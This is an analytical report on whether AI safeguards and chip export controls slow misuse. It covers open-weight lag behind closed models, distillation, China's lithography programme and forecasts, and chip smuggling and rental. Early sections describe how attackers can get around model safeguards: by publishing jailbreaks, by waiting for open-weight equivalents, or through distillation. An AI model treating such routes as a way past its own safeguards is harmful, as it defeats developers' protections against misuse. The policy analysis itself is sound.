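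He then gives up the advantage of sharing. If he publishes a jailbreak, thousands of people can use it, just as they could use an altered model, but the developer may find it too, and monitoring may detect the sudden rise in forbidden answers. The class breaks described earlier are therefore possible with closed models but tend not to last.

A developer's ability to repair safeguards and ban users helps least against somebody who needs a single answer. If a model explains something dangerous on Monday and the developer fixes the safeguard on Tuesday, the user still has the explanation. Repairs and bans are much more likely to disrupt a hacking campaign that relies on the model for weeks. Unfortunately, a biological weapons project might be more like the first case, at least if what it lacks is one piece of knowledge rather than constant help in the laboratory.

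### Waiting for an open-weight model

An attacker can instead wait for an open-weight model to catch up with the hosted one. The main drawback is the delay.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimated lag was around three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

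The average is more reliable than the lag of any one model. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is between GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released that November, which implies a lag of five to eight months. But Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range wider than the 8-point gap.

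Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That correction would raise Epoch AI's estimate of the lag to nearly eight months. The post also mentions that private tests may understate how well open-weight models perform, because the people who run these tests often rent the models from outside companies, and a badly configured copy may score worse than the original.

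In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking ability of two leading Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. This suggests that the gap in hacking was shrinking, while Epoch AI's general measure showed the overall gap growing slightly. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the hacking gap at 6 to 7 months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The gap may have widened again, or the estimates may differ only because the two organisations use different tests.

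### One ability, four months later

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, in February 2026. Someone who wanted its help that month with the kind of short, specific hacking tasks that AISI uses as tests could have tried to jailbreak it, perhaps paying an expert for several hours, with the risk that Anthropic would notice and close his account. He could also have waited until June, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on those tests at all four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert.

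From then on, he could get any help with those tasks that Opus 4.6's safeguards blocked from another source. Even if Anthropic had made the safeguards ten times stronger in July, they would not have hindered him. They could delay a patient attacker by about four months.

He would even have saved money by waiting. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 and the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on the tasks they shared. AISI also reports that safeguards hardly impeded its testing of the open-weight models, even before anyone had altered the models.

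An attacker who wanted help with a longer attack would have had to wait longer. The earlier 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, and its final result was about the same as that of Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. The delay was therefore nearly seven months for long attacks, compared with four for short tasks. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

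The latest abilities may be harder for open-weight models to match. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it declines to predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, reports that Kimi K3 made 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser. It never reached the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any code they like. The leading American models, tested with their outer safeguards switched off, reached it 20 times on average.

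Yet Kimi K3 did complete the simulated company attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best closed models. A model can try again after failing, and ten independent attempts at those odds give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. In a real network, though, defenders might notice the failures. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

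Developers of open-weight models can also shorten the wait through distillation, which means putting many questions to a closed model and training their own model on its answers. They don't need the closed model's weights, and they don't need a jailbreak because most of the questions are harmless. The closed model's developer might notice the large number of questions and ban the accounts, but it can't take back the answers already collected. Distillation might also explain why open-weight models lag more in some subjects than in others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises it as a possible reason for that model's poor results on exploits. This would make sense if the closed models refused to answer the relevant questions, since refusals are of little use for training a copy. The explanation is still a conjecture, and less training on security work would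 produce the same pattern. If it's right, safeguards on closed models are slightly more effective than the example above suggests, because they also slow down the development of the open-weight model that the attacker is waiting for.

### What a few months are worth

A delay of four to seven months recurs as long as closed models stay ahead, though it is far shorter than the decades for which some people want humanity to hold off from dangerous technologies. The newest abilities spend their first few months behind safeguards, and people who defend against misuse can work with them during that time, which AISI's trends report calls an adaptation buffer. For example, a software company with early access can use a new model to find and fix flaws in its own products before an equally capable open-weight model arrives. The wait is longer for people who can't afford a rack of expensive chips. In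 August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

The buffer helps only if defenders use it, and software companies are often slow. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. In every case the fix was already public but had not yet reached users.

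## What does it take to build an independent supply of advanced chips?

A firm that can buy the machines needs nearly four years and more than $20 billion to build a leading chip factory. A country that also has to build the machines needs far longer. China has been trying since about 2019, with tens of billions of dollars of public money, and in one detailed forecast it reaches volume chip production on its own EUV machines between 2037 and 2044. By comparison, someone refused by a closed AI model can wait four to seven months and download an open-weight model that does the same job.

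### Five steps and their suppliers

An advanced AI chip goes through five main steps, and a handful of firms dominate each.

| Step | What it involves | Suppliers at the most advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | laying out billions of transistors | mainly three firms: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens |
| Lithography machines | printing circuit patterns on silicon | ASML alone for EUV |
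| Factory | turning silicon wafers into chips | TSMC, Samsung and Intel |
| Memory | stacks of fast memory that feed the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging | joining processor and memory into one unit | mostly TSMC |

The table leaves out many smaller links in the supply chain. Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, trace the silicon back to high-purity quartz, which the United States and Germany export. Factories also need photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that takes up the printed pattern. No country has the whole supply chain at home. The United States leads in chip design but depends on the Netherlands for EUV machines and on Taiwan for most of the manufacturing, so even the country that imposes the export controls lacks a fully independent supply.

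Design software is a little different from the other steps because customers don't lose installed copies as soon as sales stop, but they do need updates for each new manufacturing process. The American government restricted sales of this software to China in May 2025 and lifted the restriction within weeks, too soon to show how long Chinese designers could have managed under it.

To make advanced chips independently, a country needs every step of the process, but it can work on them all at once, so the slowest step determines when it succeeds. For China that step is lithography. According to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, China has potential challengers to the world leaders in every chipmaking step except lithography. The combined revenue of its five largest toolmakers grew by 473 per cent after 2019. The Chinese memory maker YMTC got about half its equipment from American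 suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still call lithography "the critical chokepoint".

### A factory with bought machines

In April 2024 TSMC said its three factories in Arizona would cost more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. In March 2025 it enlarged the plan to $165 billion for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. It started building the first factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. TSMC already knew how to run such a factory and could order any machine it wanted, so a newcomer should expect to take longer.

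An EUV machine costs around $250 million, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), and the newest type costs $350 million. An immersion DUV machine, an older type that passes deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water to sharpen the image, costs nearly $90 million. A hypothetical factory with 20 EUV machines would spend about $5 billion on them. A Chinese factory's main problem, more than the price, is that ASML isn't allowed to sell it any.

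The wavelength of the light explains why these machines matter so much. The finest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how much light the optics gather, and k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. Immersion DUV uses light of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) with an NA of 1.35. If k is 0.27, the finest line is 0.27 × 193 / 1.35, or about 39 nm. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33, and at the same k the answer is about 11 nm.

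A chipmaker without EUV can still print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multipatterning. This is how factories make "7 nm" chips with DUV machines. (The name refers to a manufacturing generation, and no part of the chip measures exactly 7 nm.) But each extra exposure is another chance to misalign the pattern. If a chip has ten critical layers and each exposure has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the chip, then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of the chips survive with one exposure per layer. With four exposures per layer, 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent, survive. These figures are invented, but they show why a factory that can make a chip may still struggle to make it cheaply.

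China has advanced far in chipmaking by buying foreign machines. Its much-publicised 7 nm chips were made with DUV machines that it stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions took effect, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, another Washington group, that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion DUV machines between 2012 and early 2026. The group estimates that about 270 of these are a model that can make 7 nm chips, and that Chinese firms bought some 179 machines of that model in 2024 and 2025 alone, for more than $13 billion.

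The yearly figures are uncertain because nobody outside ASML can reconstruct them from its accounts. If they are right, more than two thirds of the immersion machines ASML sold in those two years went to China. That is at least consistent with ASML's reported sales, 41 per cent of which came from China in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025. China's share of sales then fell to 14 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

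The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that the controls had kept only the most advanced equipment from China, while toolmakers went on selling it vast quantities of other capable machines. The Netherlands has required a licence for the 7 nm-capable model since September 2024, but it can still approve individual sales.

A chip factory that runs on bought machines still depends on the firms that sold them for spare parts and maintenance, and those firms can refuse to provide either. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion DUV machines to five leading Chinese firms and servicing the machines they already own. Tom's Hardware notes that China makes its advanced chips with this equipment.

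### Building the EUV machine

Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Each droplet turns into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius and gives off EUV light. Air absorbs this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine guides it with mirrors that take months to make. The mirrors project the chip pattern onto a wafer, and the machine corrects the wafer's position 20,000 times a second, to within a nanometre.

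ASML had a working prototype of an EUV machine in 2001 and shipped sample machines in 2006, and its customers sold the first commercial chips made with EUV in 2019. The company told Reuters that getting from prototype to commercial chips took nearly two decades and billions of euros. It also relied on suppliers that were already the best in the world in their fields. The German firm Zeiss, which makes the optics, told Nikkei Asia that the optics for the newest EUV machine took over 10 million working hours. At 1,800 hours a year, one person would need more than 5,500 years to do that work.

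China has never been able to buy an EUV machine. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales in 2018, and in 2019 the Dutch government held back the first planned shipment. In 2022 the Biden administration added sweeping controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing's Made in China 2025 plan, announced in 2015, had already called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

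Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. At the time of the report, it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 is more realistic.

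The prototype is also only partly Chinese. The team used parts salvaged from older ASML machines, secondhand parts made by ASML's suppliers, and export-restricted components from Japan. The optics are the weakest point, because researchers have struggled to obtain any like Zeiss's. A team can test ideas on such a machine, but salvaged parts won't be enough to build the hundred machines a year that a national chip industry might want.

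A lack of money doesn't seem to be holding the project back. The third phase of China's main state chip fund, which began in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) and lists lithography among its priorities. That money is for the whole industry, but it far exceeds the "billions of euros" that ASML says EUV cost. Goldman Sachs expects total public and private spending on chipmaking equipment in China to reach $44.3 billion in 2026 and $60.7 billion in 2028.

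Skill is much scarcer. People with knowledge of the Shenzhen project told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Money can buy some of this skill, and China's drive to recruit chip experts abroad offered signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. But ASML's chief executive told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source often know nothing about the optics. A government that hires a few dozen engineers therefore gets only part of the knowledge and still has to assemble the rest.

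Chinese firms have since announced several advances in EUV, but not a complete machine. In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex displayed an EUV light source of just over 15 watts, which it hopes to sell within three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the firm did not switch it on at the show and that all the figures come from the firm itself. An early series of ASML production machines had sources of 125 to 150 watts, which were still too weak for high-volume manufacturing. The gap is probably wider than these figures suggest, because Langdao seems to have measured the light at the plasma, before any of it is lost on the way to the wafer.

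In late November another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million for its own light source. Its founder claims to have built China's first engineering prototype of this type of laser-driven source, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), a Russian technology news report. That claim is hard to reconcile with the source Langdao had displayed only weeks earlier.

There are good reasons to discount such announcements. According to CSIS, local governments and firms win recognition and funding in Beijing by reporting breakthroughs. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean specialist in EUV, thinks the announcements may also be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. But neither explanation fits the Shenzhen prototype, whose builders worked under false names to keep it secret,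 so it is better evidence of progress than anything firms have shown at trade fairs.

### The DUV machines of 2026

China's immersion DUV programme is much further along than its EUV programme. In July 2026, Fanny Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, for Reuters, reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion DUV machines. The company was founded in August 2023, has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and has absorbed teams from China's two main lithography firms, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* had reported the story first, a day earlier, without naming the company. It put planned output at about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027.

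"Mass production" overstates an output of five machines. Even the 20 planned for 2027 would be less than a quarter of the immersion machines that China reportedly bought from ASML in 2025. Potkin's source said the machine still needs testing and remains far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts said that producing a handful of machines is different from producing ones that work accurately and reliably over thousands of wafers.

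Accounts differ on whether any factory has a Chinese immersion DUV tool yet. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five, while The Information expected deliveries later in the year. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) says some critical components still come from Japan, so Japan could presumably slow the programme.

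In November 2026 SMEE exhibited another machine. *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, a report in the state-run Global Times, says chipmakers have processed more than 10 million wafers with earlier units. If this is true, SMEE has been more successful in ordinary chip factories than outsiders thought. But the new machine is a "dry" one that uses older kinds of light, not an immersion DUV or EUV machine.

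### When might China succeed?

People who predict when Chinese lithography will succeed often mean different things by success. It could mean that a machine produces light, makes a working chip, makes chips good enough to sell, or, at the last stage, makes them in large numbers at a tolerable cost. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, so two people who agree about China's progress could still give dates 18 years apart.

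In June 2026 the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* tried to avoid this problem by forecasting only large-scale commercial use. The DUV milestone is making 7 nm chips on Chinese immersion machines, and the EUV milestone is making chips at 5 nm or better on Chinese EUV machines. The forecasters, who work mainly on the future of AI, used two methods, both of which take a starting date for China and add the time that ASML and its customers needed.

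One way to estimate China's timeline is to compare it with the global industry's. The world's chipmakers took 23 years to get from the first commercial EUV consortium, in 1997, to 5 nm chips, in 2020. China's effort began in 2015 if counted from Made in China 2025, or in 2021 if counted from when Huawei and its partners became serious about it. At the same pace, China would reach the same point in 2038 or 2044.

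The other way compares machines. The forecasters judged that the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML's customers needed another 12 to 14 years after that to make 5 nm chips, which gives 2037 to 2039 for China. The same two methods give these results for both kinds of machine:

| Milestone | Method | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
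| 7 nm chips on Chinese immersion DUV | whole industries | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| 7 nm chips on Chinese immersion DUV | matching machines | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| 5 nm chips on Chinese EUV | whole industries | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| 5 nm chips on Chinese EUV | matching machines | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

The AI Futures Project concludes that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, then shift earlier or later if there is good reason to.

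These ranges are surely too narrow. They allow for doubt about which Chinese date corresponds to which ASML date, but not for the possibility that China's path looks nothing like ASML's. They are also based only on ASML, the one firm that succeeded. Nikon and Canon, both experienced makers of lithography machines, worked on EUV but never produced a commercial machine. The ranges therefore leave out the chance that China spends 20 years on EUV and fails.

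The news about Aishengna came a month after the forecast and changes it only slightly. The forecasters already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, and they expected its machine to resemble one that ASML shipped in 2009. ASML's 7 nm-capable machine came six years after that one, and TSMC's commercial 7 nm production came nine years after it. If Aishengna reached the 2009 level in 2026 and China then progressed at the same pace, it would reach 7 nm between 2032 and 2035, one year earlier than the matching-machines estimate in the table.

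Analysts at the bank UBS instead looked at Chinese patents on light sources and lasers, and judged them about as mature as ASML's work was in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. In September 2026 they predicted high-volume production of Chinese immersion DUV machines within two to five years, and no viable EUV machine within a decade. ASML reached mass production of EUV machines about 15 years after 2004. If China took the same time from 2026, it would get there in about 2041.

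Patents show what researchers are working on, but a firm can file many just to look successful. UBS also examined the light source, one of China's stronger areas, but not the optics, where the Shenzhen team has struggled most. Any error in the comparison therefore probably makes China look further along than it is.

The UBS and AI Futures Project estimates for DUV are compatible, though the UBS estimate seems much more optimistic. UBS predicts when China will make many DUV machines, while the AI Futures Project predicts when factories will use such machines to make many 7 nm chips. A machine that reliably prints 28 nm chips would meet UBS's criterion years before it met the AI Futures Project's.

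RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how to forecast progress towards an independent supply of advanced chips. In 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked the public whether a Chinese organisation would produce immersion DUV machines capable of at least 140 wafers an hour before January 2026, and whether one would produce or sell EUV machines capable of at least 90 wafers an hour before January 2030. A threshold in wafers per hour is useful because it rules out a prototype that prints one wafer overnight. But it doesn't measure how many of the chips work, so a fast machine that makes mostly defective chips might pass.

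RAND also consulted a panel of experts using the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), a summary of the resulting report, the panel was slightly more accurate than the crowd and stressed how little time China had. This is weak evidence for preferring expert panels. Only the DUV deadline had passed when the report appeared in May 2026, so nobody could yet tell who was right about EUV.

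| Forecaster | What should happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target (Reuters) | working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project (Reuters) | working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| UBS (TrendForce) | high-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028 to 2031 |
| UBS (TrendForce) | a viable EUV machine | not before about 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese DUV machines | 2032 to 2038 |
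| AI Futures Project | large-scale 5 nm production on Chinese EUV machines | 2037 to 2044 |

The government's date is the least trustworthy. Beijing wanted domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 but got the first few only in mid-2026, and they still contained Japanese parts. SMEE built a prototype of a simpler 90 nm machine in 2011 but had still not sold it commercially 15 years later, as far as the AI Futures Project could tell.

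### Faster or slower than ASML

China's biggest advantage is that it knows EUV works. ASML tried xenon as its light source before settling on tin, and China can skip that and many other dead ends. It can also study ASML's older machines, hire people who built the newer ones, and steal trade secrets. The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times. ASML's suppliers had to be persuaded that EUV would be profitable, whereas Chinese suppliers know that the state wants it and will fund it.

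This knowledge probably helps most in the early years. By 2010 ASML had a full prototype and had settled most of the basic choices, yet it took another ten years for TSMC to make 5 nm chips with EUV in volume. Most of that time went into making the machine powerful and reliable enough to earn money. If China has a complete prototype by 2028 and then needs only half as long, it would reach volume production in 2033, four years before the earliest date in the AI Futures Project's ranges. This is possible, but it requires both an early prototype and much faster progress after it.

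AI might provide some of that speed. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which AI systems can already help write, and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. It is harder to say how much AI will speed up the remaining work, much of which is making mirrors, running wafers and finding out what went wrong. The AI Futures Project treats this as one of the largest uncertainties in its forecast, which seems right.

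Researchers at Tsinghua University want to make EUV light another way, with a particle accelerator, but the ring would be 100 to 150 metres around and the idea remains an academic project. Even if it works, China would still need the rest of the lithography machine, including the optics and the wafer stage.

A lack of good customers for its lithography machines is the main thing that could slow China down. ASML improved its machines by working closely with TSMC, whose head of EUV described the two firms as "one team". Chinese chipmakers have less experience at the leading edge, and they have usually avoided Chinese lithography machines. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use one in its factory. This was sensible for any firm that could buy from ASML, but it meant the Chinese machines weren't getting the use they needed to improve.

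Export controls deny China good machines, but they also give Chinese chipmakers a reason to put up with bad domestic ones. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and the memory maker CXMT have accepted significant losses of chips to keep trying domestic equipment, according to Nikkei Asia. A complete ban on DUV sales would hurt Chinese chip production in the next few years, but it could also end China's need for ASML sooner. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much sooner.

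ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers, and each of its EUV machines has more than 100,000 components. China could develop most of these quickly and still have to wait for the slowest. In photoresist, for example, Chinese producers hold less than 1 per cent of their home market even for the kinds used in DUV machines, and they have barely begun research on the kind used in EUV machines. Even with its own EUV machine, China would still depend on Japan if it had to import photoresist from there.

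All this is very hard to hide. The Shenzhen project kept its teams apart and gave its recruits identity cards in false names, but sources still described it to Reuters within a year of the prototype's completion. If the AI Futures Project is roughly right, China's rivals learned of the machine at least 11 years before it could lead to advanced chips in volume. In the meantime, China can buy or smuggle finished chips, which costs far less than making them.

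## How much cheaper is it to buy, rent or smuggle chips than to make them?

A buyer under export controls would pay perhaps $525 million to $700 million for 10,000 smuggled advanced AI chips, about a thirtieth of what a leading chip factory costs. Renting the same number abroad for three months would cost about $65 million. For most buyers, then, the cost of getting around the chip chokepoint is a smuggler's mark-up or a rental bill rather than the price of a factory.

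### What a smuggled chip costs

American prosecutors say a Californian dealer bought 27 servers containing Nvidia H100 chips for about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. A standard server of this kind holds eight chips, which puts the manufacturer's price at about $35,000 a chip.

Resale prices in China could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Individual deals vary more widely. The price of one lot of about 2,000 chips rose from $50 million to over $103 million, while the price of another lot of 4,800 chips rose from $180 million to $230 million, a mark-up of 28 per cent.

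| Route | Cost | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchase, where allowed | about $350 million | 10,000 chips with the maker's support |
| Smuggled chips | $525 million to $700 million | 10,000 chips without support |
| Rental at an assumed $3 an hour per chip | about $65 million | the use of 10,000 chips for 90 days |
| A factory with bought machines | over $20 billion and nearly four years | far more than 10,000 chips, if someone will sell the machines |

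Smuggling loses some of its advantage at very large volumes. At a mark-up of $17,500 to $35,000 a chip, a country would have to smuggle between 570,000 and 1.1 million chips before the mark-ups alone reached $20 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling into China in 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 chips. Making its own chips is slower and even more expensive for China, because it has to build the EUV machines too.

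### Charges and convictions

American prosecutors have announced three large cases since late 2025. Only the smallest has produced guilty pleas.

| Case | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | at least $160 million exported or attempted | one man and his company pleaded guilty; two other men pleaded not guilty |
| Supermicro, March 2026 | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million diverted | three men charged; one pleaded not guilty |
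| Californian dealer, October 2026 | over $300 million | one man charged |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling between October 2024 and May 2025, and that the authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia goods and cash. The Wire China reported the other two men's pleas. The $160 million includes attempted smuggling. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China, which would be worth about $62 million at $35,000 each.

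In the much larger Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse a senior vice president, a sales manager and a contractor of conspiring to send the company's servers to China. The news agency AP reports that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the direction of two of them, and that at least $510 million worth went to China. Epoch AI infers from other passages of the indictment that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself, which says it is cooperating.

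In the October case, the dealer allegedly sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. According to the indictment, his company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in ten months of 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) quotes an FBI official who alleges that the dealer sold to the Chinese government.

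All these charges came long after the shipments. Prosecutors say the $510 million of Supermicro shipments took place in April and May 2025, about ten months before they charged anyone, and the Californian shipments in 2023 and 2024, about two years before charges. A buyer who needs the chips for a three-month project would have finished long before then. The buyer may also have broken no local law, because selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China.

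Fines can still make smuggling unprofitable. In February 2026 the Commerce Department announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China, according to Fortune (2026). A chip smuggler with a one in four chance of being fined at the same rate, twice the value of the goods, would expect to lose half their value, which is all he would earn at the lower mark-up of 1.5 times. At a one in ten chance, he would expect to lose only a fifth. The risk of prison adds to the expected loss, but some smugglers never face an American court.

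### How many chips get through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of all the computing power there. (One H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of one Nvidia H100.) The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. If China had about another 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and its own factories, as Epoch AI's figures imply, the smuggled share could be from a fifth to over half.

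Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. On the export side, it added up the alleged cases, deducted some for false or failed ones, and scaled up the total to include smuggling that nobody noticed. The last adjustment matters most, because 100,000 documented chips imply a total of 400,000 if outsiders notice a quarter of all smuggling, but only 125,000 if they notice 80 per cent. On the import side, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells. The two methods gave central estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000.

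The documented cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine tenths of that. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 may be in China, though this figure comes from investigative reporting and a subtraction, not from an indictment.

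Earlier estimates are lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) gave a median of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, or about 10 per cent (range 1 to 40 per cent) of the computing power for training that China acquired that year. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that 452,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled through 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts all the computing power available to China, including what it rents from Western cloud companies, at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, so smuggled chips would be about a sixth of the total. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

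Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If smuggled chips explain the whole $3.2 billion difference, that would be about 90,000 chips at $35,000 each, through Malaysia alone.

### Renting abroad

It is possible to use advanced chips without owning them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Fortune (2025) attributes this account to a Wall Street Journal report, which Malaysia's government was trying to verify.

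Renting is cheaper than smuggling for short projects. At $3 an hour, renting a chip day and night for two years costs about $52,500, which is the lower black-market price. The owner of a smuggled chip also pays for electricity and a building.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the lower and upper bounds on what Chinese firms could be using at 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower bound is about as large as Epoch AI's estimate of all the compute smuggled by the end of 2025.

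Renting computing power to Chinese companies was apparently lawful until recently. American rules barred sales of advanced chips to companies based in China, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

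BIS reversed this position in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that gives a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies.

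A Chinese company can still rent 700 chips for three months for about $4.5 million. That many chips are little use for training a leading model but may be plenty for running one. To enforce the limit, data centres will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, including those who rent through an intermediary.

The rule may also be open to challenge. BIS earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, which would surprise many companies that had relied on its earlier advice.

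### Chips sold with permission

A government can also lobby to have a ban relaxed, which may cost very little if it works. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on shipments to China of half the quantity shipped to American customers. The tariff is much lower than most smugglers' mark-ups.

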